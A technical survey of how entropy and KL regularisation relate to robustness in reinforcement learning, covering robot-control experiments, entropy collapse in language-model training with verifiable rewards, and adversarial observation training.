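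*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the duality to any objective that is concave in how often the agent visits each state-action pair. This includes objectives with KL penalties or other measures of entropy, and some imitation learning methods. The paper also proves that the regularised policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the reward that the adversary chooses. For SAC, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially as it cuts rewards, and depends on the state where its changes are penalised most.

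In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) derived the budget given above and worked out what the adversary does in each state. For the optimal policy in a problem with many steps, the worst-case change depends on the soft values:

Δ(s,a) = α log [π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)] = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The adversary lowers the reward for actions whose value is above the state's soft value and raises it for those whose value is below, until the agent is indifferent between them.

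They illustrate this on a small grid where the agent earns 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Their figures have an arrow for each of the four moves in each square. A longer arrow means a more likely move, red means the adversary cuts the reward for that move, and blue means the adversary raises it. In the square to the left of the goal, the move to the right is red, while the moves up and down, towards the water, are blue. If the policy moved right with probability 0.97 and made each of the other three moves with probability 0.01, the adversary would cut the reward for moving right by 1.36α and raise the reward for each of the others by 3.22α.

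The researchers trained policies at three strengths of regularisation. The strongest produces a policy that hedges against large changes, but it lowers the value of the regularised objective. With the weakest, the policy is almost deterministic and the adversary can do little. The colours are calculated from the formula, so they show which changes the guarantee covers, not how the policies scored in altered grids.

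### Entropy or KL divergence in the proof

An entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty towards the uniform policy by the constant α log n, which does not change the optimal policy but does change the robust set. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) uses plain entropy, for which the budget is Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1, without the reference probabilities. Unchanged rewards now exceed the budget, because with n actions the sum is n. The adversary can only raise rewards. In the example with rewards 2 and 1, it raises both to 2.31, which is log 2 more than the 1.62 under the KL penalty.

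This version also implies that a higher temperature makes the robust set smaller, which Eysenbach and Levine called somewhat surprising. Brekelmans and colleagues trace the problem to the missing reference. When the budget includes the uniform reference, the set contains the original rewards, the adversary can cut some rewards if it raises others, and the set grows with the temperature.

### When randomness is the right response

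In all of these examples, the adversary has one budget for all the actions in a state. If it could instead cut each reward separately by up to 0.5, the rewards of 2 and 1 would fall to 1.5 and 0.5 in the worst case, whatever the policy, and the agent should always take the first action. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) point out in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that some deterministic policy is optimal whenever the adversary can choose the worst case for each action independently.

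Entropy therefore protects against some kinds of error better than others. If a developer is unsure which of two actions users prefer, a higher reward for one means a lower reward for the other, so a policy that mixes them limits the damage. Mixing doesn't help if every action might yield somewhat less reward than the developer expected.

### Changed dynamics

When the dynamics change, the same action leads to a different state. Eysenbach and Levine handle this by converting a change in dynamics into a change in reward. They assume that every reward is positive and every episode has T steps, and they set α = 1.

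The first step rewrites the expected return under the altered dynamics p̃ as an average over episodes from the original dynamics p, with each episode weighted by its probability under p̃ divided by its probability under p. The second step takes the logarithm of this average and applies Jensen's inequality twice, which leaves a sum over the episode's time steps. Each time step contributes (log r)/T minus log(p/p̃), and log(p/p̃) now plays the role that Δ played above. The third step applies the duality again and replaces the adversary's worst choice with the entropy of the agent's action and the entropy of the next state.

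The outcome is a maximum-entropy problem with what they call a pessimistic reward:

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a).

The logarithm makes very low rewards weigh heavily, as in methods for risk-averse agents. The entropy term favours places where the next state is already hard to predict. Write J for the maximum-entropy objective with this reward under the original dynamics, and ε for the adversary's budget. The steps then guarantee that

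expected return under any p̃ within the budget ≥ T exp(J − ε).

The paper's theorem omits a −ε term, and without it the inequality can fail. Suppose there is a single step with two actions that both earn 1 and lead to the same state. The uniform policy then has an entropy-regularised return of 1 + log 2, or 1.69, but the theorem's lower bound on that return is 2 without the −ε. The proof drops this constant when it moves the budget constraint into the objective. Restoring it lowers the guaranteed return but doesn't change which policy maximises the bound for a given budget.

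Eysenbach and Levine also prove that, with discrete actions, the budget ε is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode, provided that the entropy of the next state is not negative. They conclude that developers can enlarge the robust set by raising the entropy coefficient. With the constant restored, −ε cancels the policy's entropy in J, so more entropy allows for more changes but doesn't raise the guaranteed return.

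### Which changes the dynamics result covers

The guarantee applies to r, but the agent has to train on r̄. Developers normally train on the reward they care about, so they need to know what the theorem guarantees for an agent trained on a given reward g. If the environment is equally noisy everywhere, the entropy term is a constant and can be ignored, and the guarantee is for the reward exp(Tg). With T = 100 steps, increasing g from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies that reward by about 22,000. A guarantee about such a steep function gives little information about the average of g. Eysenbach and Levine state that maximum-entropy RL is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. To get the guarantee for r, a developer would need to know how noisy the environment is in each state, which is hard to estimate.

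The robust set is also unusual. It measures the adversary's change at each step by the logarithm of a sum of p/p̃ over all actions and next states, which is large when the adversary makes a likely transition unlikely. The budget limits the average of this quantity, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states and none elsewhere.

In one of the paper's examples, states and actions are numbers between −10 and 10, and the next state is a weighted sum of the two plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary shifts the next state by β and increases the standard deviation to √2, which carries a penalty of β²/2 + 5.65 per step. The penalty would be infinite if the noise stayed the same, so the calculation doesn't establish protection against a steady push alone, which is one of the first changes an engineer might worry about. Even the most random policy in this example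 has an action entropy of only log 20, or 3.0 nats per step. That is less than 5.65, so the lemma's lower bound would not be enough to establish protection against any of the shifts with increased noise either.

Engineers more often define robust sets by a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new dynamics, or by the standards of classical control theory. Eysenbach and Levine don't know how their set relates to these definitions, and they accept that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust in these more common senses.

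### What happened when the environment changed

Their experiments are in some ways more encouraging than the theorem. In the first, they trained simulated robots and then changed the robots' masses, comparing maximum-entropy RL with two methods that train an adversary alongside the agent. With a large entropy coefficient, maximum-entropy RL was at least competitive with both in average return over 30 episodes and five training runs.

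The two other methods build on an older algorithm, so the comparison is not quite like for like. To check whether this explained the result, Eysenbach and Levine gave those methods larger networks, a second critic or more exploration. Most of these changes made little difference. On Hopper, though, one of these methods did best when it was given a larger network and the robot was much heavier.

In another test, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table. The researchers then put a barrier of three small blocks about halfway along the direct path, at right angles to it. The policy from ordinary RL almost always hit the barrier. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes to the goal, and some of them still worked. According to the appendix, the ordinary policy was trained with the same code but an entropy coefficient of 0.00001 instead of 0.01, which would isolate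 the effect of entropy. However, the main text names a different algorithm, TD3, as the baseline. The maximum-entropy policy also did better in a similar test in which a button had moved relative to the robot.

To test a disturbance in the middle of an episode, they moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Policies with different entropy coefficients all did well without the disturbance, but only the policy with the largest coefficient withstood the larger displacements.

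The strictest test used a robot that had to insert a peg into a hole. A search algorithm looked separately for the shift in the hole's position that most harmed each policy's performance, so this test comes closest to the worst case in the theory. But the hole didn't move in response to the robot, so the test didn't include an adaptive opponent. With small shifts, both policies succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still inserted the peg, and with larger shifts both failed.

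They also tested altered rewards on four simulated control tasks. Maximum-entropy RL and ordinary RL both earned high returns on the original reward, but only maximum-entropy RL did well on the worst-case reward. This result was almost inevitable, because the worst-case reward in their set is r(s,a) − log π(a|s), whose average is the original reward plus the policy's entropy. The maximum-entropy agent was trained to maximise that same sum, apart from the weight on entropy.

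The tests of changed dynamics are better evidence, although they don't confirm the theorem directly. The researchers didn't check whether the barrier or the shifted hole belonged to the robust set, and a policy that has learned several routes could survive such changes even if the theorem didn't apply. The results do agree with the theory that the size of the entropy coefficient matters, since a small coefficient was not enough in the tests with altered masses and the mid-episode push.

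### Why adding noise is not the same

A developer could also make a deterministic policy random by adding noise to its actions. Eysenbach and Levine compared this approach with maximum-entropy training on a flat map where the agent has to travel between opposite corners without entering penalised regions, which lie close to the early part of the route. The maximum-entropy policy kept its entropy low near these regions and became more random in the second half, where it had more room. When the researchers added an L-shaped obstacle, the deterministic policy always ran into it, while the maximum-entropy policy often went around it. Adding enough noise let the deterministic policy get around the obstacle, but also made it wander into the penalised regions.

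Under the softmax formula with temperature α = 1, a policy choosing between two actions takes the worse one 0.7% of the time if its Q-value is 5 units lower, and 47.5% of the time if it is only 0.1 lower. The policy is therefore nearly deterministic where a mistake would reduce the return a lot and almost uniformly random where it would reduce it little, whereas noise of a fixed size is the same in both cases.

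Using several routes still protects a policy only partially. Suppose one policy always takes the same route, a second splits evenly between two routes, and an obstacle blocks one of them. The second policy succeeds half the time wherever the obstacle is, while the first succeeds either always or never. If the obstacle is equally likely to block either route, both policies succeed 50% of the time on average. The second policy does better only in the worst case, which is the only advantage guaranteed by the theory. An agent that could see the obstacle and plan around it would do better than both.

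### A regulariser for uncertain dynamics

Entropy may protect mainly against changed rewards, but Derman and colleagues derived regularisers that also protect against changed dynamics. They started with a robust set and worked out the regulariser that matches it. If only the rewards are uncertain, this regulariser depends on the policy alone, but if the dynamics are uncertain too, it must also depend on the value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state.

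For the simplest sets, in which the changes at each state have a limited overall size, the penalty at state s is

‖π‖ (c + γ d ‖v‖).

Here c limits the changes in reward, d limits the changes in transition probabilities, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length of a vector. The policy vector has length 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for an even split between two actions, so the penalty favours spreading probability across actions, much as an entropy bonus does. Unlike an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient, the dynamics part of the penalty also scales with ‖v‖, the length of the vector of state values, because an unexpected transition does more damage when more future reward is at stake. With γ = 0.9, d = 0.05 and a deterministic policy, this part is 0.45 if two states are worth 10 and 0, but 0.045 if they are worth 1 and 0.

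Derman and colleagues mainly demonstrate a gain in speed. Ordinary robust planning solves a worst-case problem at every update, whereas their method only calculates a penalty. On a five-by-five grid, both methods gave the same values for a fixed policy, but theirs took 0.02 seconds and robust evaluation took 54.8. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds instead of 118.6. They did not measure how the resulting policies perform in altered grids.

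Their convergence proof also requires the changes to be small. The largest permitted d shrinks as γ approaches 1 and as the number of states grows. With 25 states, d has to be below about 0.022 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.002 at γ = 0.99.

They object that Eysenbach and Levine's result on dynamics gives only a lower bound, for specific robust sets, and that it analyses uncertainty in the rewards and in the dynamics separately. A policy that withstands each kind of change might still fail when both occur together. Eysenbach and Levine do offer a way to handle both, by treating the reward as part of what the agent observes, so that a change in reward becomes a change in dynamics. The combined guarantee still depends on the pessimistic reward.

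### More recent tests

Entropy alone seems to leave room for improvement. *DR-SAC* (2025) compares ordinary SAC with a variant that also prepares for the worst case within a set of possible dynamics. When the length of a simulated pendulum changed by 20%, the variant performed 35% better than SAC. In a spacecraft-landing task with engine power changed by 20%, the variant averaged a reward of 240, while every other method fell below 180. SAC and the variant both include an entropy term, so these results show that explicit preparation for changed dynamics adds something to entropy, not that entropy is useless. The analysis by Derman and colleagues gives reason to expect this.

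*Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) compares SAC with a variant that adds a relative-entropy term (a KL penalty), in a test where friction suddenly increases after 300,000 steps of training on HalfCheetah. When friction rose to 2.5 times its original value, SAC became unstable and never regained its earlier performance, while the variant lost less performance and recovered faster. The test appears to measure how quickly an agent can relearn, which doesn't necessarily predict how well a finished policy copes with such a change.

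Encouraging predictable behaviour instead of randomness has also produced robust policies. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) trained simulated walking robots to prefer action sequences that are easy to predict and compress. Across six tasks, the resulting policies did better overall than those from the comparison methods when the researchers changed the robots' masses, added noise to the actions or added a little noise to the observations. The researchers attribute this to simple behaviour having fewer variations for a disturbance to upset.

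This counts against any general rule that more random policies are more robust, but it doesn't contradict the barrier experiment, because the disturbances differ. Knowing several routes helps when one of them is blocked. Making a robot slightly heavier or its sensors noisy doesn't block a route, and a simple, regular gait may be the better defence.

None of these three comparisons isolates the effect of the entropy coefficient, since the methods differ in other ways too. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a better design for that purpose, with only PPO, because comparisons between algorithms are so uncertain. It trains ten models at each of five entropy settings without noise in the observations. Adding noise afterwards allows a comparison of policies that differ only in their entropy setting and chance variation between runs.

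## Loss of entropy in the training of language models

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, its entropy often falls almost to zero early on. Researchers call this entropy collapse. They mainly worry that the model stops discovering better solutions, which is a different problem from coping with changed dynamics, such as the heavier robots and blocked routes in earlier tests. Few experiments have tested whether collapse also makes the finished model brittle.

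### Tokens and checkable answers

At each position in a response, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy that training programs report is usually the entropy of this distribution, averaged over all positions. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters whose average entropy started at about 0.25 nats, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.93 and 0.07. Entropy differs greatly from token to token, which the average does not show. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that words which guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", consistently have higher entropy.

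Small per-token entropies add up over a long response. At 0.25 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a total entropy of 250 nats. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is still 10 nats, the same as for a uniform choice among about 22,000 responses, though many of these might differ only in wording.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several responses to each problem, and a program checks the final answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If all eight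 are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, entropy under GRPO dropped sharply within 50 training steps and soon came close to zero, whether the program made eight updates from each batch of responses or only one. With one update per batch, the model learns only from its current responses, so reusing outdated responses can't be the main cause of the drop.

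### Entropy and accuracy

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and coding problems without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. The first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the models' total loss of entropy and 76% of their total gain in accuracy.

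They found that a simple curve fits the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, but three different training algorithms gave the same curve. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5, 38% at 0.1 and 40% at zero, so only about two percentage points remain to be gained once entropy has fallen to 0.1. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps for one family of models and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point.

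The fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. A model that learns to favour correct answers becomes both more certain and more accurate, and the two changes slow down together. Cui and colleagues also warn that the curve may not be universal, because other groups have seen different patterns with other models and data.

Later work has narrowed the scope of the curve reported by Cui and colleagues. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two models with GRPO and five variants of it, several of which control entropy. The variants that kept more entropy were not consistently more accurate. One variant, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the larger model scored 71.0% on a standard mathematics test, against 71.8% with plain GRPO. These results don't contradict the original curve, which covers only runs without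 entropy control. Cui and colleagues also found no relation between accuracy and the entropy level they set by intervening.

### Why likely tokens become more likely

A language model gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If an update changes the score of token a by Δz(a), the entropy at that position changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a)),

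where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the tokens that were already likely get the larger increases. Under one of the update rules that Cui and colleagues analyse, Δz(a) is the learning rate times the token's advantage. What matters is then the covariance between log-probability and advantage.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and only the likely one leads to a correct answer. The average reward is 0.9, so the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, and the covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.198. With a learning rate of 0.1, entropy falls by about 0.02 nats from 0.325. If only the unlikely token leads to a correct answer, the covariance is −0.198 and entropy rises by about 0.02 nats.

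Entropy collapses largely because the answers a model initially favours are usually right. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy problems. A few tokens have a very large influence. In the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 across the top 0.02%.

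The formula assumes that the model can adjust the scores at each position independently, which isn't true of a neural network. Yu, Li and Wu checked the formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from runs that had not failed. It predicted the correct direction of change in 42 of them, and the median error in the predicted size was 12.7%. Their test starts from the change in scores, so it supports the first step of the explanation more than the claim that advantages drive the change. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a case in which a one-step estimate of this kind predicts constant entropy, but the entropy changed in the experiments, and how it changed depended on clipping, PPO's limit on the size of updates.

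### Entropy bonuses and sampling temperature

The classical remedy is a bonus for the policy's entropy in the current state. Cui and colleagues tried four weights for this bonus. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference, and at 0.01 entropy grew out of control. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with the other settings.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention*, ran a similar test on a model that answers geometry questions about images. Plain GRPO reached 52.5% accuracy. Entropy bonuses with weights of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.005 gave 52.4%, 53.2% and 49.2%. The gain at 0.001 is within the variation between their three runs, but the loss at 0.005 exceeds it. They conclude that a small weight may be too weak and a large one may bias training. This is plausible, since the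 bonus rewards uncertainty whether or not it helps to solve the problem. However, the comparison lists only accuracy, so it doesn't show how each weight affected entropy.

Their own method, SaEI, changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the model's entropy, and collects half of the responses from the altered version. It does not change the training objective. It ignores the tokens with the highest and lowest entropy when calculating this direction. SaEI reached 55.0%, or 53.9% when it did not exclude these tokens.

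*Reasoning with Exploration* proposes adding a capped entropy term to each token's advantage. The gradient calculation treats this term as a constant, so it gives more credit to uncertain steps in successful responses without directly pushing entropy up. Developers can also raise the sampling temperature, which is separate from α and makes the model's choices more random as it generates text. According to *STARE* (2026), a higher temperature only delays entropy collapse.

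### Asymmetric clipping

PPO and GRPO divide each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the response. A token stops contributing to the update once this ratio passes a limit in the direction that the advantage favours, usually 1.2 for increases and 0.8 for decreases. The upper limit mostly restrains unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 never reaches it, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1.

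DAPO, an open-source training system that Qiying Yu and colleagues described in 2025, therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, a change known as clip-higher. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy, so a developer can preserve entropy by loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower one. The limits have these effects because only tokens that remain in the update can change the entropy, as *BAPO* (2025) explains.

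Clipping has no effect if the program makes just one update per batch, because every ratio is then 1. For this case, Xu and colleagues estimate how much each token's update would raise or lower entropy, then rescale the updates that raise it and those that lower it so that their effects cancel. If the lowering effects add up to three times the raising effects, the method halves the lowering updates and multiplies the raising ones by 1.5. They report better accuracy and steadier entropy than with existing methods, on two models and six mathematics tests.

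### Restricting a few influential tokens

Cui and colleagues developed two methods that act directly on tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a random sample of these tokens, 0.02% of all tokens, out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest covariance in the update but adds a penalty when the policy's predictions for them diverge from those of the policy that generated the responses. The table gives their reported average scores on seven mathematics tests.

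| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Plain averages of the seven scores differ from these figures by up to 1.3 points. They put Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov on the smaller model, but both methods still beat the other two. Clip-higher raised entropy and accuracy at first, then became unstable.

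Clip-Cov has been less reliable elsewhere. In a single run by Yu, Li and Wu on a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The responses grew until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a correctly formatted final answer. With nearly every response wrong, GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from, so the model didn't recover. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of many training runs, still recommends Clip-Cov over a general entropy bonus or looser clipping, but warns that it slows collapse and doesn't always prevent it. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

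### Keeping entropy within bounds

When an agent takes many turns to finish a task, the main difficulty may be entropy that swings up and down rather than entropy that collapses. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue this in *EPO*, where they trained language models on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments that can take more than 30 turns and give a reward only at the end.

Their method combines an entropy bonus with a smoothing term, which penalises any token whose entropy H falls outside a range around the average H̄ from earlier training steps:

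max(0, κₗH̄ − H) + max(0, H − κᵣH̄).

The constants κₗ and κᵣ set the range of entropies that carry no penalty. If H̄ is 0.8, κₗ is 0.5 and κᵣ is 1.5, that range is 0.4 to 1.2, and an entropy of 0.1 carries a penalty of 0.3.

On ScienceWorld, the success rate was 0.8 to 1.0 with the smoothing term and 0.5 to 0.6 without it. Without the term, the method also earned little reward until step 40, while the full method was learning by step 20. Both versions used the entropy bonus, so the comparison is evidence for controlling entropy over time but doesn't show what the bonus contributes.

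The benefit depends heavily on the underlying algorithm. Adding the full method raised average success on ScienceWorld from 38.4% to 96.8% with PPO, but only from 81.6% to 83.8% with GRPO, perhaps because GRPO was already stable. The pattern reversed on a set of household tasks, where GRPO gained 12.5 points and PPO about 1.

### The dispute over the KL penalty

Developers used to add a KL penalty towards the starting model mainly to stop the policy from overfitting to a learned reward model. Such overfitting is less of a risk when a program checks the answers, and the penalty discourages every departure from the starting model, including improvements. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the penalty kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy. They note that most recent work on reasoning, including DAPO, omits it.

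One reason to keep the penalty is that these experiments tested only accuracy on mathematics, while the penalty also limits how far the model's behaviour changes on other tasks. Checking answers also doesn't remove every way to overfit, since a response can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning and still earn the full reward. A model can still learn under a weak penalty, as in SaEI's training, where the penalty had a weight of 0.01 and accuracy on geometry questions rose from 39.3% to 56.2%.

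This reply rests more on the penalty's purpose than on experimental results. Yu, Chen and colleagues didn't train SaEI without the penalty, so their results can't show that it helped. Cui and colleagues did compare runs with and without it, but not on tasks unrelated to the training, where the penalty should help most. Their evidence is enough to reject the penalty as a way to raise mathematics scores, but not to show that removing it is harmless. KL-Cov also worked well with a penalty on only a few tokens, measured from a recent policy, which suggests that the problem comes from tying every token to the starting model.

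### Does entropy collapse make a model brittle?

Entropy collapse often comes with less varied answers, and it may stop training from improving the model further. There is little evidence that it makes models fail when the task changes.

The evidence on lost exploration is indirect. Accuracy levels off when entropy runs out, and some methods that preserve entropy reach higher accuracy. But GTPO's results show that a model can remain accurate with almost no entropy, and a bonus that keeps entropy steady doesn't necessarily help. These experiments measure training progress, and a model that stopped improving early may still be reliable at what it has learned.

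Researchers measure the loss of variety in a model's responses with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%. With 64 responses per problem, the first model almost certainly solves both problems, while the second still solves only one.

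Yu, Li and Wu measured pass@64 and estimated the effective number of different strategies among each model's correct solutions. A language model grouped the solutions by strategy, and people checked a sample of the groupings. The effective number is 2 if two strategies are equally common, but falls to 1.38 if one of them accounts for 90% of solutions. The table covers their 7-billion-parameter model. EP-GRPO, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, adjusts each token's credit according to entropy.

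| Training method | Correct with one response | Pass@64 | Strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

On the larger model, training roughly doubled the share of problems solved with one response, but no method improved pass@64. GTPO, which had very low entropy, did worst on pass@64 and retained the fewest strategies. On the smaller model, four of the six methods slightly improved pass@64, while GTPO lowered it from 92.8% to 85.6%. Each method was run only once, so the small differences mean little, but GTPO's declines in pass@64 are large and appear at both model sizes.

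A fall in total entropy doesn't always mean that useful variety has gone. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the entropy of a whole response splits exactly into

H(response) = H(correct or wrong) + p H(response | correct) + (1 − p) H(response | wrong).

Some of the fall in entropy during training probably comes from the model making fewer mistakes. In Yu, Li and Wu's experiments, wrong responses generally had higher entropy per token than correct ones. Suppose correct responses have an entropy of 200 nats, wrong ones have 300, and the model is right half the time. The entropy of its responses overall is then about 251 nats. If the model learns to be right every time and its correct responses stay as varied as before, the overall entropy falls to 200 nats.

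Tests on shifted tasks are less common and give mixed results. Yu, Chen and colleagues trained models on geometry questions and tested them on two other sets, one on visual illusions and one on broader visual mathematics. KL-Cov scored 1.9 points higher than GRPO on the geometry questions but 0.8 points lower on average on the other two sets. After training on a larger, more varied set of problems, KL-Cov scored 0.6 points higher than GRPO on the same two sets. SaEI scored highest on those two sets after both kinds of training, beating GRPO by 0.4 points in the first case and 1.5 in the second. These differences are small, and the methods differ in other ways besides how much entropy they preserve.

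The EPO researchers also tested their agents on new variants of the task types in ScienceWorld. PPO succeeded on 38.4% of familiar variants and 39.1% of new ones, while EPO succeeded on 96.8% and 96.2%. PPO's agents were therefore poorly trained, but they did no worse on new variants than on familiar ones. The change in the task was mild, though, and a larger one might have shown a difference in how well the two methods generalise.

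*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe entropy collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less well. If an overconfident model fails on a new task, its confidence gives users less warning. Entropy also fell faster on the kinds of prompts used in training than on others, so near-zero entropy measured on the training data may overstate how certain the model is elsewhere.

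None of these experiments used an opponent that adapts to the model, as attacker-defender training does. High entropy during training might not help against such an opponent, because developers often deploy or test a model by always taking its most likely token, which makes it deterministic. Cui and colleagues always took the most likely token on four of their seven tests.

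## Training penalties that simulate an attacker

Researchers in simulated robot control have included an attacker in training, which the experiments on entropy collapse did not do. Adversarial training adds a second learner that disturbs the agent as it practises. Another approach adds a smoothness penalty, which grows when a small change in what the agent observes causes a large change in how it acts. An entropy bonus also corresponds to an adversary in the proof, but training with the bonus does not simulate one.

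### A second learner

In 2017 Pinto and colleagues trained an agent together with an adversary that disturbed the forces acting on the agent. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting policies as robust in tests but without a theoretical guarantee. In 2019 Tessler and colleagues studied disturbances to the agent's actions.

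Much of the later work alters observations. The robot's joints are where they are, but its sensors report something slightly different. The agent and the adversary then share one objective, which the agent maximises and the adversary minimises:

max over π, min over ν of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ].

Here sₜ is the true state, the adversary's policy ν turns it into a false observation s̃ₜ, and the agent draws its action aₜ from π(·|s̃ₜ). The adversary can change each number in the observation by at most ε. Researchers call the set of observations within this limit a ball. For Walker2d, the simulated two-legged robot, an observation consists of 17 numbers, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and ε is usually 0.05 on that scale.

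A 2021 method called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) approximates a solution by training the adversary and the agent in turn. It first freezes the agent and runs it on observations that the adversary alters. The adversary receives −r at each step, and a policy-gradient update makes the most damaging alterations more likely. ATLA then freezes the adversary, runs the agent again and updates it to increase r. Because both learners need fresh experience, ATLA takes about twice as many steps as ordinary training. In the comparison by Nakanishi and colleagues, on most tasks ATLA used 10 million steps and PPO used 5 million.

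### A penalty for changing the action

In 2020 Huan Zhang and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, now known as SA-Reg (state-adversarial regularisation). When Nakanishi and colleagues added it to SAC, the actor minimised

E[ α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a) ] + κ E[ max KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|s̃)) ],

where the maximum runs over all observations s̃ in the ball around s. The first average is SAC's usual actor loss, and κ sets the weight of the penalty.

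In each training step, the program draws a batch of stored states. Starting from a random point in the ball around each state, it takes five gradient steps towards the observation that changes the action distribution most. It then calculates the KL divergence between the action distributions for the stored state and the observation it reaches, adds κ times the result to the loss and updates the actor. The robot never has to act on a false observation. The program widens the ball gradually during training, from zero to its full size.

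The penalty measures changes in the policy's action distribution, so a random policy can keep it low even if false observations shift its average action. Suppose the policy is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a false observation shifts its mean by 0.1. The KL divergence between the original and shifted distributions is 0.1²/(2σ²), which is 0.5 at σ = 0.1 but only 0.02 at σ = 0.5. If the developer later switches off the randomness so that the policy always takes its mean action, the false observation changes the action by 0.1 in both cases.

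SA-Reg also does not account for how much harm a change of action does. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. In clear weather the narrow bridge is the better choice, but in fog a small steering error there could be fatal. SA-Reg penalises a given steering error equally on both bridges. An adversary that learns from the agent's losses over the whole journey would give the agent a reason to take the wide bridge.

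### How much return an attacker can take

SA-Reg does protect against an attacker who plans ahead, provided that the action distribution hardly changes anywhere in the ball. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ [2R/(1 − γ)²] E[TV(π, π_wc)].

J(π) is the ordinary expected return, and π_wc is the resulting policy when the best possible attacker chooses every observation. R is the largest reward in absolute value. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The theorem corrects the constant in a 2020 bound and replaces a maximum over states with an average.

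The bound is very loose. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 20,000. Every return then lies between −100 and 100, so no attacker could reduce the return by more than 200, and the bound adds information only if the average distance is below 0.01. It guarantees a loss of at most 20 only if the distance is 0.001 or less. For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, any change of action gives a distance of 1, so the bound is useless wherever an attacker can move the action even slightly. The ordinary scores that Andam and colleagues report come from deterministic policies.

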